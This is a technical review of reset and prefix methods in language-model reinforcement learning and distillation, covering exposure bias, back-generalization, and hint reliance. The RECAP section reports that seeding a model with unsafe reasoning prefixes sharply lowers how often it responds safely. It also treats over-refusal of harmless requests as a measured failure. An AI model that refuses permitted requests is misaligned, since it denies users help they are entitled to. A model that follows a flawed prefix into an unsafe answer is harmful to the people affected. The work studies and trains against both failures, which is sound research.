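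Larger models were worse than smaller ones at recovering from short irrelevant passages. Such passages are a harsh test, since a model solving an algebra problem is unlikely to start explaining photosynthesis by itself. Inserted wrong solutions are closer to the mistakes models really make, and the models struggled with those as well. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after a wrong solution helped considerably, but accuracy stayed well below that of a fresh attempt.

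Recent work on distillation, where a small student model learns from a larger teacher, includes measurements on less artificial text. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) compares a student's predictions with its teacher's on 1,000 examples with responses of more than 100 tokens. The accumulated error was larger on the student's own prefixes than on the reference prefixes, and the gap grew with length. A constant gap per token would also make the accumulated gap grow, so this result doesn't prove that errors cause further errors.

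*The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) describes on-policy distillation, which gives the student feedback on every token of its own text, as the usual remedy. *DistillLens* (2026) reports that on-policy methods score better than training on fixed teacher responses but usually train more slowly. The *DistillLens* method trains only on fixed responses, yet it reduces exposure bias as Arora and colleagues define it. So a student can become more robust to its own errors, at least somewhat, without training on them.

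### Must errors grow with the square of the length?

The upper bound T²ε comes from older theory about imitation learning. As with expert resets, the worst case is an early mistake after which the learner loses a point at every later step.

*Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives quadratic growth for distillation too, but for a different quantity, the distance between the teacher's and student's distributions over whole responses. That bound is looser than necessary, because adding up the errors along the teacher's path limits this distance to Lε for L steps. The second factor of L applies only when counting how many steps go wrong after the first mistake.

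Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, question the assumption that ε stays fixed as responses get longer. They study a learner trained on n demonstrations by maximum likelihood, the same loss as in supervised fine-tuning. If the expert always makes the same choice in the same state, then with probability at least 1 − δ

J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here J is the expected total reward, π\* is the expert, π̂ is the learner, R is the largest possible total reward and Π is the set of policies that the model can represent. The length doesn't appear. If the logarithm is 100, R is 1 and there are 10,000 demonstrations, the learner loses at most 0.08, whether a response has 100 tokens or 10,000. (For a real network, the logarithm would be far larger.)

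The proof counts a whole response as wrong if the learner and the expert disagree anywhere in it. Both write the same text until their first disagreement, so the chance of a disagreement is the same whether the expert writes the text, as in teacher forcing, or the learner does, as when the model is used. Likelihood training keeps this chance low for whole responses, and longer demonstrations provide more tokens to learn from, so the error per token can fall as length grows.

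This guarantee has conditions:

- The model must be able to represent the expert's policy exactly.
- The complexity of the policy must not grow with length, which is plausible only if the same weights serve every position.
- The total reward must have a fixed maximum, as it does when a response gets a single score.

People also don't write the same response every time. When experts' responses vary like this, the error shrinks more slowly, and halving it can take four times as many demonstrations. The error still doesn't depend on length if the other conditions hold.

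In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, lengthening episodes from 50 to 500 steps didn't noticeably increase the learner's loss. But when a small transformer learned to close brackets in the correct order, the loss grew with length. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer bracket sequences requiring a more complex policy. The weights of the expert network also grew with length, which supports their explanation. Human writing may well resemble the bracket task more than the walking task.

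The first condition is the most doubtful for language models. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, drop it and measure how far the learner's whole responses are from the expert's. If the best available model has a squared distance of ε², where ε is now a distance and not an error rate, likelihood training on H-token responses can still end up with a model whose squared distance is of order

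min(1, ε²H)

With ε² = 0.001 and H = 1,000, this is of order 1, so the learner's text could be almost nothing like the expert's even though a good model was available. One method avoids this growth but is computationally impractical. In the worst case, any training loss that sums per-token losses multiplies the error by a factor proportional to H.

The barrier also covers losses in which an expert labels the learner's own states, so it probably applies to on-policy distillation. It doesn't obviously apply to reinforcement learning, because a reward for the whole response isn't a sum of token losses. A small student can rarely represent its teacher exactly, which may be why distillation researchers keep encountering exposure bias.

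Practising on its own mistakes can also help a learner for a reason unrelated to length. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step problem in which the expert's first move follows a complicated pattern, but the learner can easily make up for a wrong first move at the second step. A learner that only copies demonstrations needs many of them to learn the pattern, while one that can ask the expert what to do after its own first move needs only a few episodes. Resetting this learner to the state after the expert's first move would prevent it from practising how to recover from its own.

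### What a clean prefix leaves out

Once the model has generated its first token after a human prefix, its context includes its own text, and the reward reflects how it handles any mistakes in that text. Reinforcement learning therefore removes the mismatch between training and use within the continuation. The mismatch remains where the prefix ends, because the model always continues human-written openings in training and its own openings in use.

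When a 20-token summary is cut at a random point and the model continues it, the model writes on average only 0.53 of the first five tokens per episode, compared with all five when it starts from the bare prompt. If mistakes are equally likely at every position, it gets about a tenth as much practice at repairing early ones. It also never has to recover from a bad first word.

Starting half of the episodes from the bare prompt raises the average about fivefold, to 2.8 tokens. The model then encounters its own early mistakes in the same proportions as in use. It can learn to make fewer of them, because the update covers the opening of the response, and to recover from the rest, because responses that recover score higher. But if every attempt at a problem from the bare prompt fails, the rewards provide no gradient for learning to avoid mistakes or recover from them.

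This gap may hardly matter for short summaries. DR-PO's win rate was highest when every episode began with a human prefix, which is unsurprising if, as He and colleagues found, a model continues its own openings almost as well as human ones.

Reasoning models seem to depend much more on how a response begins. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models continue the first 200 words of another model's reasoning about harmful requests. A 32-billion-parameter model responded safely to 72% of the requests on its own, but to only 35% when it continued the reasoning of a much less safe 1.5-billion-parameter model. The small model's rate rose from 14% to 51% when it continued the large model's reasoning. The researchers saw the same pattern with flawed openings in mathematics.

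### Training from flawed prefixes

Peng and colleagues use this sensitivity to train models to recover. Their method, RECAP, resets the model to bad reasoning:

1. For a harmful request, the trainer takes the opening from a model with weak safety training. For a harmless request, it comes from a model that refuses too much.
2. The model in training continues the reasoning and writes a response.
3. The reward depends on the request and the final response, so the model scores well only if it abandons the flawed line of thought.
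4. A variant of GRPO updates the continuation and masks the prefix.

The training set had 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 maths problems, which never received a prefix. The table compares RECAP with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data, with results averaged over three runs. The figures are percentages of safe responses, except that the fourth row is a helpfulness score and the last is accuracy.

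| Test | 8 billion, ordinary | 8 billion, RECAP | 14 billion, ordinary | 14 billion, RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 96.8 | 99.7 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Harmful requests with a flawed prefix | 79.2 | 98.7 | 80.5 | 98.1 |
| Disguised harmful requests | 72.9 | 88.8 | 77.6 | 91.7 |
| Harmless requests that look harmful | 78.0 | 91.9 | 96.8 | 96.8 |
| Maths problems | 82.2 | 83.6 | 88.8 | 90.0 |

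The second row shows a large gain on what the models were directly trained to do, although the test prefixes came from a different model than the training prefixes. The third row is more informative about resets, because its prompts had no prefix. Ordinary reinforcement learning did better on these prompts early in training, but RECAP later overtook it.

Peng and colleagues also varied the share of safety prompts that received a prefix, using the 8-billion-parameter model. As this share increased, safety rose and then fell. When every safety prompt had a prefix, the model still did better than with ordinary training, but worse than with a mixture, because it never learned to begin safe reasoning by itself. Adding prefixes to half of the safety prompts gave the best balance between safety and helpfulness. This is fairly direct evidence for mixing in prompts without prefixes. Prefix length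 mattered in a similar way, and prefixes of 500 words worked better than prefixes of 700.

Training with safe prefixes instead of flawed ones produced a clearly less safe model than ordinary training did. The researchers explain that the model could earn the reward by following the good opening, without learning to correct a bad one.

That result can be reconciled with the gains from correct prefixes on hard maths problems because the tasks differ in difficulty. On those problems, a correct prefix makes success common enough for GRPO to learn from. On harmful requests, the model soon succeeds almost every time. A safe prefix then leaves even less to learn, while a flawed one makes the task harder again. At the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model's final success rate of 96.8%, only 23% of groups of eight attempts would contain both successes and failures, compared with 84% at its 79.2% success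 rate after a flawed prefix.

Flawed prefixes can help only if the mistake can still be fixed. A model can abandon an unsafe line of thought at any point before its final response, but a lock sequence with one wrong press fails regardless of the later presses. Mathematics falls between these cases, and Peng and colleagues leave open which flawed solutions would be useful for training. In programming, SRPO's continuations sometimes succeeded even when the prefix contained an error, so training from such prefixes would give the model some successes to learn from.

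## Why does skill learned after a prefix carry over to the bare prompt?

If a policy were stored as a table, with a separate row of next-token probabilities for every possible preceding text, practice at continuing *My landlord kept my whole deposit over a* would change only the rows for texts that begin with those words. The model would still open its summary that way about once in 15,000 attempts, so even perfect endings could raise its success rate from the bare prompt by at most 0.007 percentage points. Prefixes in mathematics can be thousands of tokens long. If the model gave each of 4,000 tokens a probability of 99%, it would reproduce the prefix three or four times in 10¹⁸ attempts.

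Unlike this table, a language model can improve on bare prompts after training only on problems with prefixes. Setlur and colleagues found this effect and named it back-generalization.

### Training without any bare prompts

Most methods that use resets also train on bare prompts, and this mixture can help even a tabular policy, which cannot generalize between states. Suppose a model finds the key idea in one attempt out of 100 and then finishes correctly 5% of the time, so it succeeds once in 2,000 attempts. If practice after a prefix raises the finishing rate to 80%, it succeeds once in 125. The share of groups of eight attempts with at least one success rises from 0.4% to about 6%, and ordinary training can then reinforce the openings that led to those successes. This explanation is called stitching, because the model joins its own rare good openings to endings it learned separately.

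To rule out that second stage, Setlur and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B without bare prompts, using only prefixes whose lengths fell within a fixed band. They then tested it with prefixes of every length, including none. Accuracy rose first near the trained band, then at shorter lengths, and finally on the bare prompt. When the band contained only very long prefixes, the gains spread more slowly, but accuracy on bare prompts had still improved measurably after 800 training steps.

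Prefixes from another model family worked less reliably. When Llama trained from prefixes of Qwen's solutions, its gains still carried over to the bare prompt if the range of prefix lengths included moderately short ones. When most of the prefixes were long, gains on the bare prompt remained limited even after 800 steps. The later part of another model's solution may be so unfamiliar to Llama that practicing from there has little effect on how it starts its own solutions.

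### The model changed its strategy, not just its endings

If stitching were the whole explanation, the model would still begin its responses to bare prompts the same way. Setlur and colleagues checked this on two hard problems. For each, they trained the model on prefixes of one stored solution and counted how often its responses contained a keyword for a particular strategy.

On one problem, more than half of the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, which determines which lists of friend counts are possible in a group of people. At the start of training, about 90% of the model's responses to the prefixed problem mentioned it too. That share fell steadily during training, while mentions of "Dirichlet Theorem", initially in under 2% of responses, became more common. The early part of the model's responses to the bare prompt changed in the same way, although the model never trained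 on that prompt.

On the other problem, over 90% of the prefixes may not have contained the keyword, yet its frequencies with and without a prefix still changed together. The model was evidently not just learning to repeat the prefix. But a keyword is a crude sign of a strategy, and two problems are a very small sample. The counts also don't show whether the new strategy caused the higher accuracy.

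### A solved problem as the prefix

Another experiment replaced the prefix with a complete solution to a different problem. In one problem, a league has divisions of 16 and 14 teams, and every team has played the others in its division once. Extra games between the divisions must bring every team to the same total, k. Both divisions play the same number of extra games, so 16(k − 15) = 14(k − 13) and k = 29. A related problem is to find when new friendships among 300 people can give everyone exactly k friends. In both problems, every member of a network needs the same number of links. A third problem, about projecting a sphere onto a plane, is unrelated to these two.

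Setlur and colleagues trained the model on the league problem with the solved friendship problem in its context, then tested it on each problem alone. Its pass@4 was 63% on the league problem and 60% on the friendship problem, which it had not been trained to solve. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the league problem reached a pass@4 of only 18% on that problem and transferred little to the friendship problem. These figures correspond to single-attempt success rates of about 22%, 20% and 5%. Swapping the two problems gave similar gains. With an unrelated problem in the context, training did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the target problem.

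The 60% is the more surprising result, because the model earned no reward for answering the friendship problem. On the league problem, the related solution could raise success simply by serving as a hint that made rewards more common. To check whether the model had memorised the solution in its context, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to that text without the context. Training barely changed this probability, and the final model reached the same answer in different words.

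The unrelated problem is a good control because it shows that a worked solution in the context isn't enough by itself. But the experiment uses only three problems, and the researchers chose the related pair by hand. The evidence would be more convincing if a similarity measure fixed in advance predicted the amount of transfer across many pairs.

### Going back to the beginning

Qu and colleagues attribute the transfer in POPE to the tendency of reasoning models to revisit earlier steps. A prefix puts the model in a state from which it can succeed, but the model often checks the earlier steps, restates the problem or starts again rather than simply continuing. When such an attempt succeeds, training also rewards the text the model wrote after returning to a point near the beginning. From the bare prompt, the model then only needs to reach one of these early states rather than reproduce the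 whole prefix.

They tested this by changing the instruction that accompanies the prefix. The usual instruction was to study the partial solution and complete it, while the new one was not to repeat, paraphrase or mention any of it. When trained with the new instruction, the model solved more problems with the prefix but fewer without it than when trained with the usual one.

The researchers also compared solutions to a problem about the largest possible value of a sum. The human who wrote the prefix tried one particular sequence of numbers. After training with the usual instruction, the model's solution from the bare prompt used some of the prefix's general ideas, such as looking for extreme cases, but not that sequence. After training with the new instruction, its solution hardly resembled the prefix.

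This supports the explanation, although part of the effect can be described more simply. POPE quotes the prefix in the prompt, so anything the model restates becomes part of its own response and is included in the update. The model therefore gets some direct training on the ideas in the prefix, in its own words and with a positive signal only when the attempt does better than average. Forbidding restatement removes that training. POPE also trains on an equal number of bare prompts, so the experiment can't show how much transfer would occur without them.

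### Measuring the dependence on a hint

A quantity called hint reliance gives a more exact version of the idea of overlap. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, define it for a response y to a prompt x with a hint h as

ρ = log π(y | x, h) − log π(y | x)

It is near zero if the model would be about as likely to write the response without the hint. Let p_h and p be the success rates with and without the hint, and let ρ_c be the average reliance of the correct hinted responses. Then

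ρ_c = log( p_h / p ) + KL( correct responses with the hint ‖ correct responses without it )

The KL term can't be negative, so p ≥ p_h × e^(−ρ_c), where p is the success rate without a hint, p_h is the success rate with one, and ρ_c is the average reliance. If the model succeeds half the time with a hint and the average reliance is 3, it must succeed at least about 2.5% of the time without one.

For a pure reset, this bound matches the table. Every response begins with the prefix u, and the continuation has the same probability whether the model wrote u or was given it, so the reliance is −log π(u | x). The bound becomes p ≥ p_h × π(u | x), where the right-hand side is the chance that the model writes the prefix unaided and then finishes correctly.

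When the prefix is in the prompt instead, the response may rely on it much less, because the model may write a full solution that would also make sense without it. A response that starts in the middle of the argument would make much less sense without the prefix. POPE's ban on restating the prefix probably increased reliance for this reason, though Qu and colleagues didn't measure it.

Xia and colleagues used the idea to train a second model that writes hints for problems on which every attempt has failed. The second model is rewarded for hints that lead to some successes and some failures, and the reward shrinks as reliance on the hint grows. For one geometry problem, an 18-word hint suggested introducing a parameter and then eliminating it, and the first model succeeded 13% of the time. Without the penalty on reliance, the hint was 108 words long and set up the equations, and the first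 model succeeded 38% of the time.

The penalty raised average accuracy on maths tests without hints from 23.7% to 24.6% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and from 42.7% to 44.2% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. These gains are small and reported without error bars, but they are in the same direction as the result of POPE's experiment. The theorem doesn't guarantee them, because it compares two success rates of one fixed policy and doesn't describe what an update will do. In practice, the researchers also divide the reliance by the length of the response. A value of 0.01 per token looks low, but it adds up to 10 over 1,000 tokens, and the guaranteed minimum success rate is then less than one in 20,000.

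### Is backtracking necessary?

The explanations in POPE and PrefixRL are more similar than they first appear. Suppose a model reads a long prefix, writes "let me start again" and solves the problem from the beginning. Its context still contains the prefix, so a tabular policy would treat this as a different state from the bare prompt and learn nothing about that prompt from the success. Backtracking can help only if the network represents the two contexts similarly. Qu and colleagues accept this and suggest treating the model's internal representation, rather than the text, as the state.

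The two accounts still differ on what makes the representations similar. In POPE's account, the model has to revisit early steps. Setlur and colleagues emphasize the shared representations more, through which learning could also transfer between two contexts that need the same approach. They agree that backtracking brings the contexts closer together, and they describe their account as speculation.

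If backtracking is essential for transfer, transfer should nearly disappear in a model that never backtracks. It should also depend more on how often the model backtracks than on whose text it has read. If shared representations can be enough for transfer, some should remain without backtracking, and it should be strongest between problems that require similar reasoning.

The model's strategy changed on bare prompts even though none were in the training data, which shows that shared weights matter. The restatement experiment suggests that backtracking over the prefix also matters. The results on related problems fit shared representations particularly well, but they don't rule out backtracking, because the model could have gone back over the friendship solution while working on the league problem.

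*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) gives some indirect support for shared representations. It identified internal features associated with generalization in models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Switching these features off lowered scores by about 12 to 25 points on selected questions from two unfamiliar tests, and strengthening them in the original models raised scores. So reinforcement learning can improve performance on different tasks through the same internal features, but this study didn't involve prefixes.

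Transfer can also fail. In the Prefix-RFT study, starting every attempt from a masked prefix did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning. Either explanation could account for this, because DeepSeek-R1's style was unfamiliar to the model and the model may have rarely backtracked.

A cleaner test would train only on prefixed problems and mask from the loss every passage in which the model backtracks to an earlier step. The model would still write those passages, so its success rate after the prefix would be the same at first, but the update would not reinforce them. If bare-prompt accuracy still rose, practice at backtracking would not be necessary for the skill to carry over.

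### How much depends on the opening?

Training with pure resets never directly updates how the model writes the text before the cut. An experiment that does the reverse may show what this leaves out. *Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Prefix Optimization* (Rocha Filho, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained only the first few tokens of each solution. A small model of about a billion parameters wrote the first 32 tokens, and a much larger model with fixed weights wrote the rest. PPO trained the small model to write openings that led to correct answers. The table shows the larger model's accuracy in percent on four maths tests.

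| Larger model | Opening | MATH-500 | AIME | AMC 2023 | Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Its own | 67.4 | 23.0 | 40.3 | 19.1 |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Trained | 74.4 | 25.8 | 50.0 | 22.4 |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | Its own | 62.0 | 32.8 | 45.0 | 29.0 |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | Trained | 67.8 | 49.1 | 46.2 | 34.6 |

Openings of 8 to 32 tokens all helped the larger models. These models learned nothing, so the whole gain came from starting them differently. The first words can decide whether a model works step by step in prose or writes a program, and one approach may suit the model much better. Rocha Filho and colleagues conclude that at least some of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from choosing a better strategy.

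Other work also finds that models can learn a lot from the start of a response. *Well Begun, Half Done* (2025) focuses reinforcement learning there and reports accuracy gains of up to 14.6% from training on about a quarter of the generated tokens. *Fast and Effective On-Policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) trains a student model with a teacher on only the first part of the student's responses. This matched the performance of training on full responses with 2 to 40 times less computation.

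Given these results, training only after long prefixes is risky. If the model's main weakness is choosing a poor approach, the prefix has already set the approach, so the model can learn to choose better only through back-generalization. Training on some bare prompts as well is a simple safeguard when the model sometimes succeeds from them.

On very hard problems, the decisive choice may come much later than the 32nd token. Setlur and colleagues gave their starting model longer and longer prefixes of solutions to five such problems. Its accuracy stayed near zero until the prefix reached a key step, then jumped. Better first words would help little if the model still missed that step. The prefixes used in training usually included the step, so the update didn't directly teach the model to find it. A reasoning model can still reconsider its approach after the prefix, as one did with the Erdős–Gallai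 theorem. Its choice of strategy is then part of the text it trains on.

### Summaries and chat

Nobody appears to have tested back-generalization directly for summaries or for chat replies written without reasoning, where a model can't normally backtrack and start over. DR-PO improved summaries from the bare prompt after training only from human prefixes, but some of those prefixes were only a few tokens long. Short prefixes give the model practice near the prompt without backtracking, so DR-PO's gain needed much less back-generalization than PrefixRL's.

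RECAP comes closer to showing this carryover in chat, since it made the model safer than ordinary training did even when every safety prompt began with flawed reasoning. But the model could succeed only by abandoning that reasoning, which is a form of backtracking. The evidence from ordinary dialogue is even weaker. In the main REFUEL comparison, training only on the last turn of stored conversations improved performance across all the turns little or not at all.

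A direct test on summaries would take little compute. A trainer could place every cut in the second half of the human summary, then compare the first ten tokens the model writes from the bare prompt before and after training. If backtracking is essential, those openings should barely change. If shared representations are enough, a model that learns to end with concrete details might also start to open with them. The transfer could also be harmful, since a model trained only on endings might begin a summary as if the reader already knew the story.
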